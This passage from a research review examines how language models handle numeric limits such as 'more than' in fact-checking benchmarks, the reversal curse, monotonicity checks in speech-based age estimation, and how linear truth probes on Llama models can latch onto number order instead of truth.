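| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10% to 25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25% to 50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50% to 100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

Aarnes and Setty found the largest gains for changes of up to 25%, with a peak between 10% and 25%. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to compare quantities. They argue that a model that only recognised editing would have improved equally for changes of every size, or most for the most obvious ones.

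However, the original model already got 96.7% of the most distant changes right, so it could gain at most 3.3 points there. As a share of the original model's errors, the improvement was smallest for the closest numbers. The groups also include claims that were already false before the edit, and for those, the distance from the original number doesn't measure the distance from the truth. The pattern therefore fits a real improvement in comparing numbers but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

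Whether a slightly different number makes a claim false depends on how exact the claim has to be. In *NumPert*, a model accepted a figure of $330,000 when the evidence gave $300,000, and its output described the difference as minor. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) discusses how people read such numbers. A round number like 100 often covers nearby values, so readers may accept "Messi scored a hundred goals" if he scored 101. They are less likely to accept "101 goals" if he scored 100, because nobody expects 101 to be a rounded figure. A scientific article may require an exact match where a social media post doesn't.

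*A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) prompts a model to accept approximate matches, such as 4.8 to 6.2 for "about 5", and also to watch for directional words such as "increase". The word "about" makes this tolerance explicit, but "more than" sets a boundary, so the two instructions can conflict. For example, 4.9 is close to 5 but doesn't support "more than 5".

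### When the number changes in the evidence

Changing the evidence but not the claim is a stronger test, because a model can't get the answer from the claim's wording alone. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset called VitaminC from edits to Wikipedia. For each factual edit, annotators wrote one claim that was true according to the old sentence and false according to the new one, and another for which the reverse held.

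VitaminC contains many claims about limits because its annotators were told to avoid copying exact figures where possible. Otherwise, a model could have recognised true claims by the words they shared with the evidence. For a sentence about the number of coronavirus cases, an annotator might write "there are more than z confirmed cases", with z between the old and new figures.

A classifier trained on an earlier fact-checking dataset, FEVER, changed its verdict on only 56% of the VitaminC pairs. Adding VitaminC examples to the training data raised this to 86%. Both figures count any change of verdict, whether or not the verdicts were correct.

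Aarnes and Setty used the real Wikipedia edits that changed a number, which gave them 11,887 test items. These include 5,227 pairs in which the claim is the same but the two versions of the evidence require opposite verdicts. The table gives pair accuracy and the two kinds of error for Qwen3-8B:

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
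| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| QuanTemp, all edits | 78.4% | 54.5% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The model that had done so well on edited claims did much worse here than the one without fine-tuning. The last two columns show the share of pairs with each type of error, and a pair with both errors counts in both columns. For the QuanTemp model, pair accuracy and the two error rates add up to about 101%, so it got both verdicts wrong in about 1% of pairs. In almost all the other failed pairs, it gave both versions the same verdict, answering True twice in about 31% of pairs and False twice in about 14%.

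### Approximate equality instead of inequality

One of the model's errors was to judge that a film with takings of $24.9 million "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty found the same pattern in other errors and concluded that the model was checking whether the two numbers were roughly equal. Here is how that rule compares with the correct one for the claim "grossed more than $25 million":

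| Figure in the evidence | Correct verdict | Verdict from approximate equality |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | False | False |
| $24.9 million | False | True (wrong) |
| $26 million | True | True |
| $80 million | True | False (wrong) |

A model can do well on the QuanTemp edits by learning to accept numbers close to the one in the evidence and reject distant ones, without using the words "more than". An originally true claim usually contains such a close number. Edits that keep the claim true keep the number close, and edits that make it false move the number further away.

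Under some labels, a model that makes this mistake is scored as correct. One of the paper's examples changes "over 30 million" to "over 10–15 million" and labels the result false. But if over 30 million people filed claims, then over 15 million did too, so a model that understood "over" correctly would be marked wrong. Similarly, *NumPert* criticises a model for failing to reject the claim that a scheme had created "more than 2 million" work opportunities, over 1 million of them taken up by young people. The evidence gave 2.5 million and 1.1 million, which satisfy both limits.

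Approximate equality explains both columns of errors in the VitaminC results. A model using this rule accepts false claims when the true figure is just on the wrong side of the limit and rejects true ones when the figure is far beyond it. Sorting the errors by distance from the limit would test this explanation, as would scoring claims with and without a limit separately. Like the coarse cues that Sasaki and colleagues found in comparisons of quantities with units, the rule works on most examples but fails close to the boundary.

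Two other changes could have contributed to the fall. VitaminC evidence has a median length of 26 words, while the QuanTemp evidence used in training had a median of 535. Aarnes and Setty write that this makes the measured deficit conservative, but if the unfamiliar evidence put the models at a disadvantage, the measured deficit would be larger. The model without fine-tuning also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict, while the fine-tuned models gave only the verdict. This can't explain the whole fall, because the model trained on VitaminC also gave only verdicts and did far better.

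Changing the prompt corrected only some of the errors. Aarnes and Setty wrote a prompt explaining that a claim with a limit is true only if the figure satisfies the limit, even if the two numbers are close. This raised pair accuracy from 54.5% to 69.2%. Another prompt, which asked the model to extract and compare the numbers step by step, lowered pair accuracy to 46.2%. The model still wrote only a verdict, without the requested reasoning.

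### Training on both kinds of edit

Training on VitaminC fixed the problem because each claim about a limit appears once as true and once as false. When "more than $25 million" is paired with both $24.9 million and $26 million, a model that accepts any nearby number will be wrong half the time, so it has to learn which side of the limit the figure falls on.

Aarnes and Setty's data-cleaning program normally deleted examples with repeated claims, which would have removed one member of every pair and left 7,987 of the 16,000 VitaminC examples. To preserve the contrast within each pair, they changed the program to delete only examples that repeated both the claim and the label.

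The model trained only on VitaminC had an accuracy of 80.9% on the QuanTemp test, compared with 97.5% for the model trained on QuanTemp. The VitaminC model was right on 92.3% of the edits that changed a value, 72.7% of those that preserved it and 57.9% of those that masked it. Some of the gap therefore comes from how the test treats masked numbers. A model trained on both datasets had an accuracy of 98.2% on QuanTemp and a pair accuracy of 97.2% on VitaminC, slightly better than each specialised model on its own test.

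Part of the improvement over the original Qwen3-8B arises because that model gave no usable answer to 704 of the 11,887 VitaminC items, which Aarnes and Setty counted as errors. On the items it did answer, it was 96.7% accurate, close to the 98.3% of the model trained on both datasets. Much of the joint training's benefit on VitaminC therefore came from avoiding the damage caused by training on QuanTemp alone and from producing answers in the right format.

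It is also unclear how well the training would work on claims from another source. The training and test sets share no Wikipedia pages, but the same group of annotators wrote the claims in both, following the same instructions. Earlier training on antonym swaps and other automatic edits helped little with questions edited by hand.

### Few tests swap "more than" and "less than"

VitaminC changes the evidence but usually keeps the comparison word. Fact-checking tests contain few antonym swaps, such as changing "more than $25 million" to "less than $25 million".

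The closest example in VitaminC concerns Toyota Prius sales. One claim states that they were "less than 5 million units" and made up "over 65.5%" of the company's sales. The other changes "less" to "more" and "over" to "less than". Wikipedia first gave 4.7 million and 66.8%, and later 5.264 million and 65.4%, so each claim is true for only one version. Because both limits change together, a model could give the right verdicts by checking only one of them.

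Aly and Vlachos came close to a direct test with 1,638 edited versions of claims that the evidence supported. Some edits added a correct limit, such as "at most 15" for a true value of 12, and others added a wrong one, such as "at most 10". They measured how often a model that had correctly marked the original claim as supported kept that verdict after the edit. A classifier based on the 7-billion-parameter model MistralOrca kept it for 37.8% of claims with correct limits and 32.9% of those with wrong ones. Whether the limit was correct made little difference to its verdicts, and it rejected most of the correct versions. The figures for *TabVer*, a system that writes out a logical proof, were 49.1% and 31.8%.

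Other tests reverse directional words that don't set a limit. *ClimateViz* (2025) makes false claims about charts by changing words such as "increased" to "decreased". *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from scientific papers and replaces phrases such as "high concentration" with "low concentration", swaps the two sides of comparisons, or changes numbers. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it recognised 93% of the supported claims but 23% of the contradicted ones. The reasoning model o3 recognised 74% of the supported claims and 61% of the contradicted ones. These scores combine all the types of edit, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from directional words.

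Outside fact-checking, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) has 7,596 sentence pairs for testing whether one statement about a number follows from another. Its program makes a true conclusion by changing a number and adding "more than" or "less than". It makes a contradiction by changing the number without adding a phrase, or by adding a phrase without changing the number. It never makes a contradiction by changing the number and adding the wrong phrase, so a model could do well without distinguishing "more than" from "less than". *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) shows that three rules about where the phrases appear give the right answer for 82% of the pairs without comparing numbers.

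VitaminC could supply a better test. For the film claim, a tester could pair both "more than $25 million" and "less than $25 million" with evidence of $24.9 million and then of $26 million. The claim would be true in two of the four combinations. A model that relied on approximate equality would accept all four, so its accuracy would be 50% and its pair accuracy zero.

### Over 18 but not over 13

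Moving a limit can reveal a contradiction even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. Anyone over 18 is also over 13, so a model that says a speaker is over 18 but not over 13 must be wrong in at least one answer. This rule is called monotonicity. As the age t in "Is the speaker over t?" rises, the correct answer can change from Yes to No but never back, so a Yes for t requires a Yes for any lower age.

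The rule reverses for "under", since anyone under 13 is also under 18. The same logic applies to amounts. In an example from *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests, having had more than two drinks implies having had more than one.

Two age limits allow four combinations of answers, of which only one is contradictory. With k limits there are 2^k combinations, but only k + 1 are consistent, because the answers can change from Yes to No at most once. Five limits give 32 combinations, of which 6 are consistent.

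Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, asked models whether speakers were over 13 and whether they were over 18. The speakers were children aged about 5 to 11, and the models received either recordings or transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni gave usable answers. Of 8,340 pairs of answers, 264 (3.2%) put the speaker over 18 but not over 13. These contradictions occurred in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test condition.

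The low rate of contradictions is weak evidence that the models understand the two limits. The right answer to both questions was always No, and a model that always said No would never contradict itself. A model could contradict itself only if it wrongly said that a child is over 18.

Even the overall rates can show contradictions. Gemini said Yes to "over 13" for 6.0% of recordings with quiet classroom noise and to "over 18" for 10.7%. If the answers were consistent, the second rate could not be higher, so at least about 4 of the 84 pairs must have been contradictory. Chance could explain some of these. Stewart and colleagues asked every question three times, so comparing the repeats would show whether the contradictions tend to involve the same recordings.

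The models' age estimates also disagreed with their Yes-or-No answers, much as the models in the river comparisons made choices that contradicted their own figures. For spontaneous speech from the younger children, Nemotron answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of recordings but estimated an age over 13 for only 8.9%. For short transcripts of the older children, Nemotron's average estimate was 22.4 years, yet it answered Yes to "over 13" only 1.2% of the time.

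Stewart and colleagues used this disagreement to reduce errors by counting a speaker as 13 or older only if the model answered Yes to "over 13" and estimated an age of at least 13. For recordings, this brought the error rate below 3% in 10 of 12 combinations of model and study. It worked less well for Nemotron on six-second recordings, where 23.6% of the children still passed at least once in three attempts.

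## What models learn about a relation and its opposite

A wrong answer to a reversed question can mean that a model has not learned the relation correctly or that it can't retrieve the fact. These causes are hard to tell apart in ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly which facts their training text contained and in what form. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on text about invented people.

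### Training on invented families

The text describes small groups of people, such as a married couple and a friend, each with a job. For the training groups, the text states every relation in both directions, for example, that Edward is the husband of Gabriel and that Gabriel is the wife of Edward. "Husband" and "wife" are converses here, and so are "father" and "son". Friendship is symmetric, so it is its own converse. For another 500 groups, with different people, the text states each relation in only one direction.

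The model first learns to predict the next word in the text about all the groups, then trains on answering questions about the training groups only.

Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of inference. In one, the text has stated that A is the husband of B, and the question is who A's wife is. In the other, the prompt introduces two new people, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and the model must supply the missing name.

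With 2,000 training groups, 12-layer models got more than 95% of the first kind right but almost none of the second. Between 5,000 and 10,000 groups, accuracy on new people rose from 18% to 95% for converses and from 34% to 97% for symmetric relations. The wording also had to vary. With 10,000 groups, accuracy on converses was 13.5% when each group had one version of its text and 95% when it had ten.

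GPT-2 small, already trained on ordinary text, needed more examples but showed a similar jump. Its accuracy on converses was 6% before the extra training, 37.5% after 30,000 groups and 98.9% after 50,000.

However, a model could pass these tests without understanding the relation words. For example, a model that always writes the other name will correctly complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" with A. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching may solve some of these prompts.

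The questions about the 500 groups may have the same weakness. In the paper's example, Gregory is Noah's husband and Raymond is Noah's friend. When asked for Gregory's wife, the model can answer "Noah" just by naming the person it links to Gregory. A stricter test would give Gregory both a wife and a friend and ask for each.

### Reversed order and the reversal curse

Zhu and colleagues also varied which of the two names the question supplies. Here are four questions about the fact "A is the father of B":

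| Word in the question | Original order (answer: B) | Reversed order (answer: A) |
|---|---|---|
| father | A is the father of who? | Who is the father of B? |
| son | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of who? |

A model should do badly on the bottom row if it hasn't learned what "son" means, and on the right-hand column if it can only recall the names in the order it learned them.

The models did about as well on converses as on the relations stated in the text when the question kept the original order, but they were far less accurate on both when it reversed the order. With 2,000 training groups, they correctly inferred over 95% of the unstated converses in the original order, but they never got more than about half of the stated facts right in reversed order.

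Friendship showed the same gap, although it has no opposite word that a model could misunderstand. The gap nearly disappeared for jobs, which the training text described in both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". It also nearly disappeared in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right.

A language model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. A sentence that starts with A trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, after training in one direction, the right answer to the reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

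The reversal curse differs from misunderstanding an opposite word. "Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine?" contains both names, so the model doesn't have to produce either from memory. But a model trained only on sentences that give the river's name before its length could fail to answer "Which river is 2,850 kilometres long?" because of the reversal curse.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging the names isn't always a valid way to reverse a fact. A model that reversed every fact this way would handle friendships correctly but get comparisons of length wrong.

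A model that answers correctly in both directions may not have learned that both express the same fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. They found little evidence that the resulting models store a fact in a form that works in both directions. Instead, the models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions separately.

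### Learning "smaller than" through new tokens

Zhu and colleagues tested family relations and friendship, but not comparisons. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested "smaller than" by adding ten new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained only the embeddings of these tokens, so any understanding of "smaller than" had to come from the existing model.

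The smallest training set stated only that each token was smaller than the next, which is enough to work out the whole order. But when asked whether a token was smaller than the one before it, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.01. For true comparisons between more distant tokens, the average was at least 0.97.

Both results are consistent with a model that had learned to treat every comparison as true, because it had never seen a false one. The training also included questions such as "Is it wrong that a is smaller than b?", where affirming the comparison means answering "No", so a preference for "Yes" can't explain the results.

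A larger training set added true comparisons between distant tokens and examples showing that no token is smaller than itself. On reversed comparisons, Llama 3 8B then gave the right answer an average probability of 0.12 for neighbouring tokens, 0.45 for tokens six places apart and 0.97 for tokens nine places apart. The researchers count only the results for eight and nine places as successes. The 0.97 comes from a single pair, since only one pair among the ten tokens is nine places apart.

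When the researchers averaged the embeddings from ten training runs, the tokens lay in order along a curve, much like the model's embeddings of ordinary numbers. The pattern did not appear in single runs.

Shaki and colleagues blame the reversal curse on the word "is", which can express either equality or membership of a group. "Students are humans" doesn't imply that humans are students. In their tests, Llama 3 8B often answered correctly that if a equals b, then b equals a. But the yes-or-no questions supplied both tokens, so the model never had to recall a missing one. Zhu and colleagues found the reversal curse even with "is the friend of", which doesn't have this ambiguity, so the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

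### How a truth probe can learn the wrong feature

Researchers can also study what a model has learned by examining its internal activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained such probes on Llama 2 models. They gave each model statements they had labelled true or false and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. The aim of training a linear probe is to find a direction in these activations along which true statements score higher than false ones.

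Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ₋, from the average of the true ones, μ₊, to get the direction θ = μ₊ − μ₋. After centring the activations on zero, the probe classifies a statement with activation x as true if the dot product θ · x is positive.

Two of their datasets contain statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one". Each has 1,980 statements, one for every ordered pair of different numbers from 51 to 99, excluding multiples of ten.

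In the "larger than" set, a statement is true exactly when its first number is larger. A probe trained only on this set can therefore learn to detect whether the first number is larger, without detecting truth. A probe that does this will misclassify every "smaller than" statement.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is 3 if the first number is larger and −3 if it is smaller. The second is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. For "larger than" statements, the true average is (3, 1) and the false average is (−3, −1), so their difference is θ = (6, 2). If the probe trains on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the first coordinate averages out to zero and θ = (0, 2).

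| Statement | Activation | Score with θ = (6, 2) | Score with θ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 is larger than 54 (true) | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| 54 is larger than 81 (false) | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| 54 is smaller than 81 (true) | (−3, 1) | −16 (wrong) | 2 |
| 81 is smaller than 54 (false) | (3, −1) | 16 (wrong) | −2 |

The model in this example represents truth, but the probe trained on one set gives more weight to the order of the numbers than to truth. If the order and truth coordinates have sizes a and b instead of 3 and 1, a true "smaller than" statement scores 2(b² − a²), so the probe fails on these statements whenever a is greater than b.

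Real probes showed a similar failure. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, its accuracy was 7% for Llama 2 13B and 55% for Llama 2 70B. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared these results with those of a classifier trained only on the wording of the statements, without a language model. It scored 99% on new "larger than" statements and 0% on "smaller than" ones. A probe's high score on the kind of statement it was trained on is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

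### Training on both words

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements generalised better to other topics. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Garg's wording-only classifier scored 49% on the same test, no better than chance, so something other than wording must connect true statements about numbers with true statements about Spanish.

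The gain in accuracy did not make the probe's direction better at controlling the model. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They then measured how far the model's answers moved towards the opposite label. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as genuine true ones, or the reverse. These are the scores for the averaging probe:

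| Model | Training statements | False made to seem true | True made to seem false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | "larger" only | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | "larger" only | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | "larger" and "smaller" | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Adding the opposite word made the direction much less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model and made almost no difference in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. As expected, adding negated statements to a set about cities raised the scores in the smaller model, from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97.

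### Where truth directions fail

Later studies tested whether one direction separates true from false statements across different sentence forms. They used "not" instead of opposite comparison words, but the difficulty is similar. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" may learn that Paris and France go together, and so label "Paris is not in France" as true.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, passed on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and passed on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

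They counted a probe as successful if its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, was above 0.5. This is a low standard, because a probe only slightly better than chance would pass.

The result can also depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

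Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the two versions of this model, close to where the change occurs. Some of their failures might therefore disappear at a later layer.

Other failures remained in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained information about truth that the first probe mostly missed.

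Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three. The statements also became longer as they became harder, so length could have contributed to this result.

The prompt can also change the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made that direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when the same statements appear as questions, as they do in many reversal tests.

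Neither study included "larger than" and "smaller than". Training on one phrase and testing on the other at every layer of a newer model would show whether the failure in Llama 2 also occurs there.

### Readable features and used features

Researchers who train a model on invented text can control what is in its training data, which they can't do when they test an ordinary model. Probes can find information that a model's answers don't express. For example, Yuchi and colleagues could identify the larger of two numbers from the activations of models that often chose the wrong one. Probes can also detect an influence on an answer before the model gives it, such as the lean towards Yes or No that Arcuschin and colleagues found before the reasoning began.

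*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) swaps the arguments of a causal question, asking a model whether one thing causes another and then whether the second causes the first. It compares the model's Yes or No answers with the output of a probe, and concludes that models can encode the direction of cause and effect even when their answers don't reflect it.

But a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to check for this, which is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes. Another is to replace part of the activations, as Sasaki and colleagues did for quantities with units.

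In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested an existing truth probe by breaking its direction into smaller features and disabling some of them. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour.

The way researchers fit a probe can make this problem worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that a probe fitted by ordinary linear regression can predict a variable well even when changing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't have the expected effect. Chance correlations in the training sample can give weight to directions that the network doesn't use. Probes with a penalty on large weights were mostly reliable when the researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best in such interventions.
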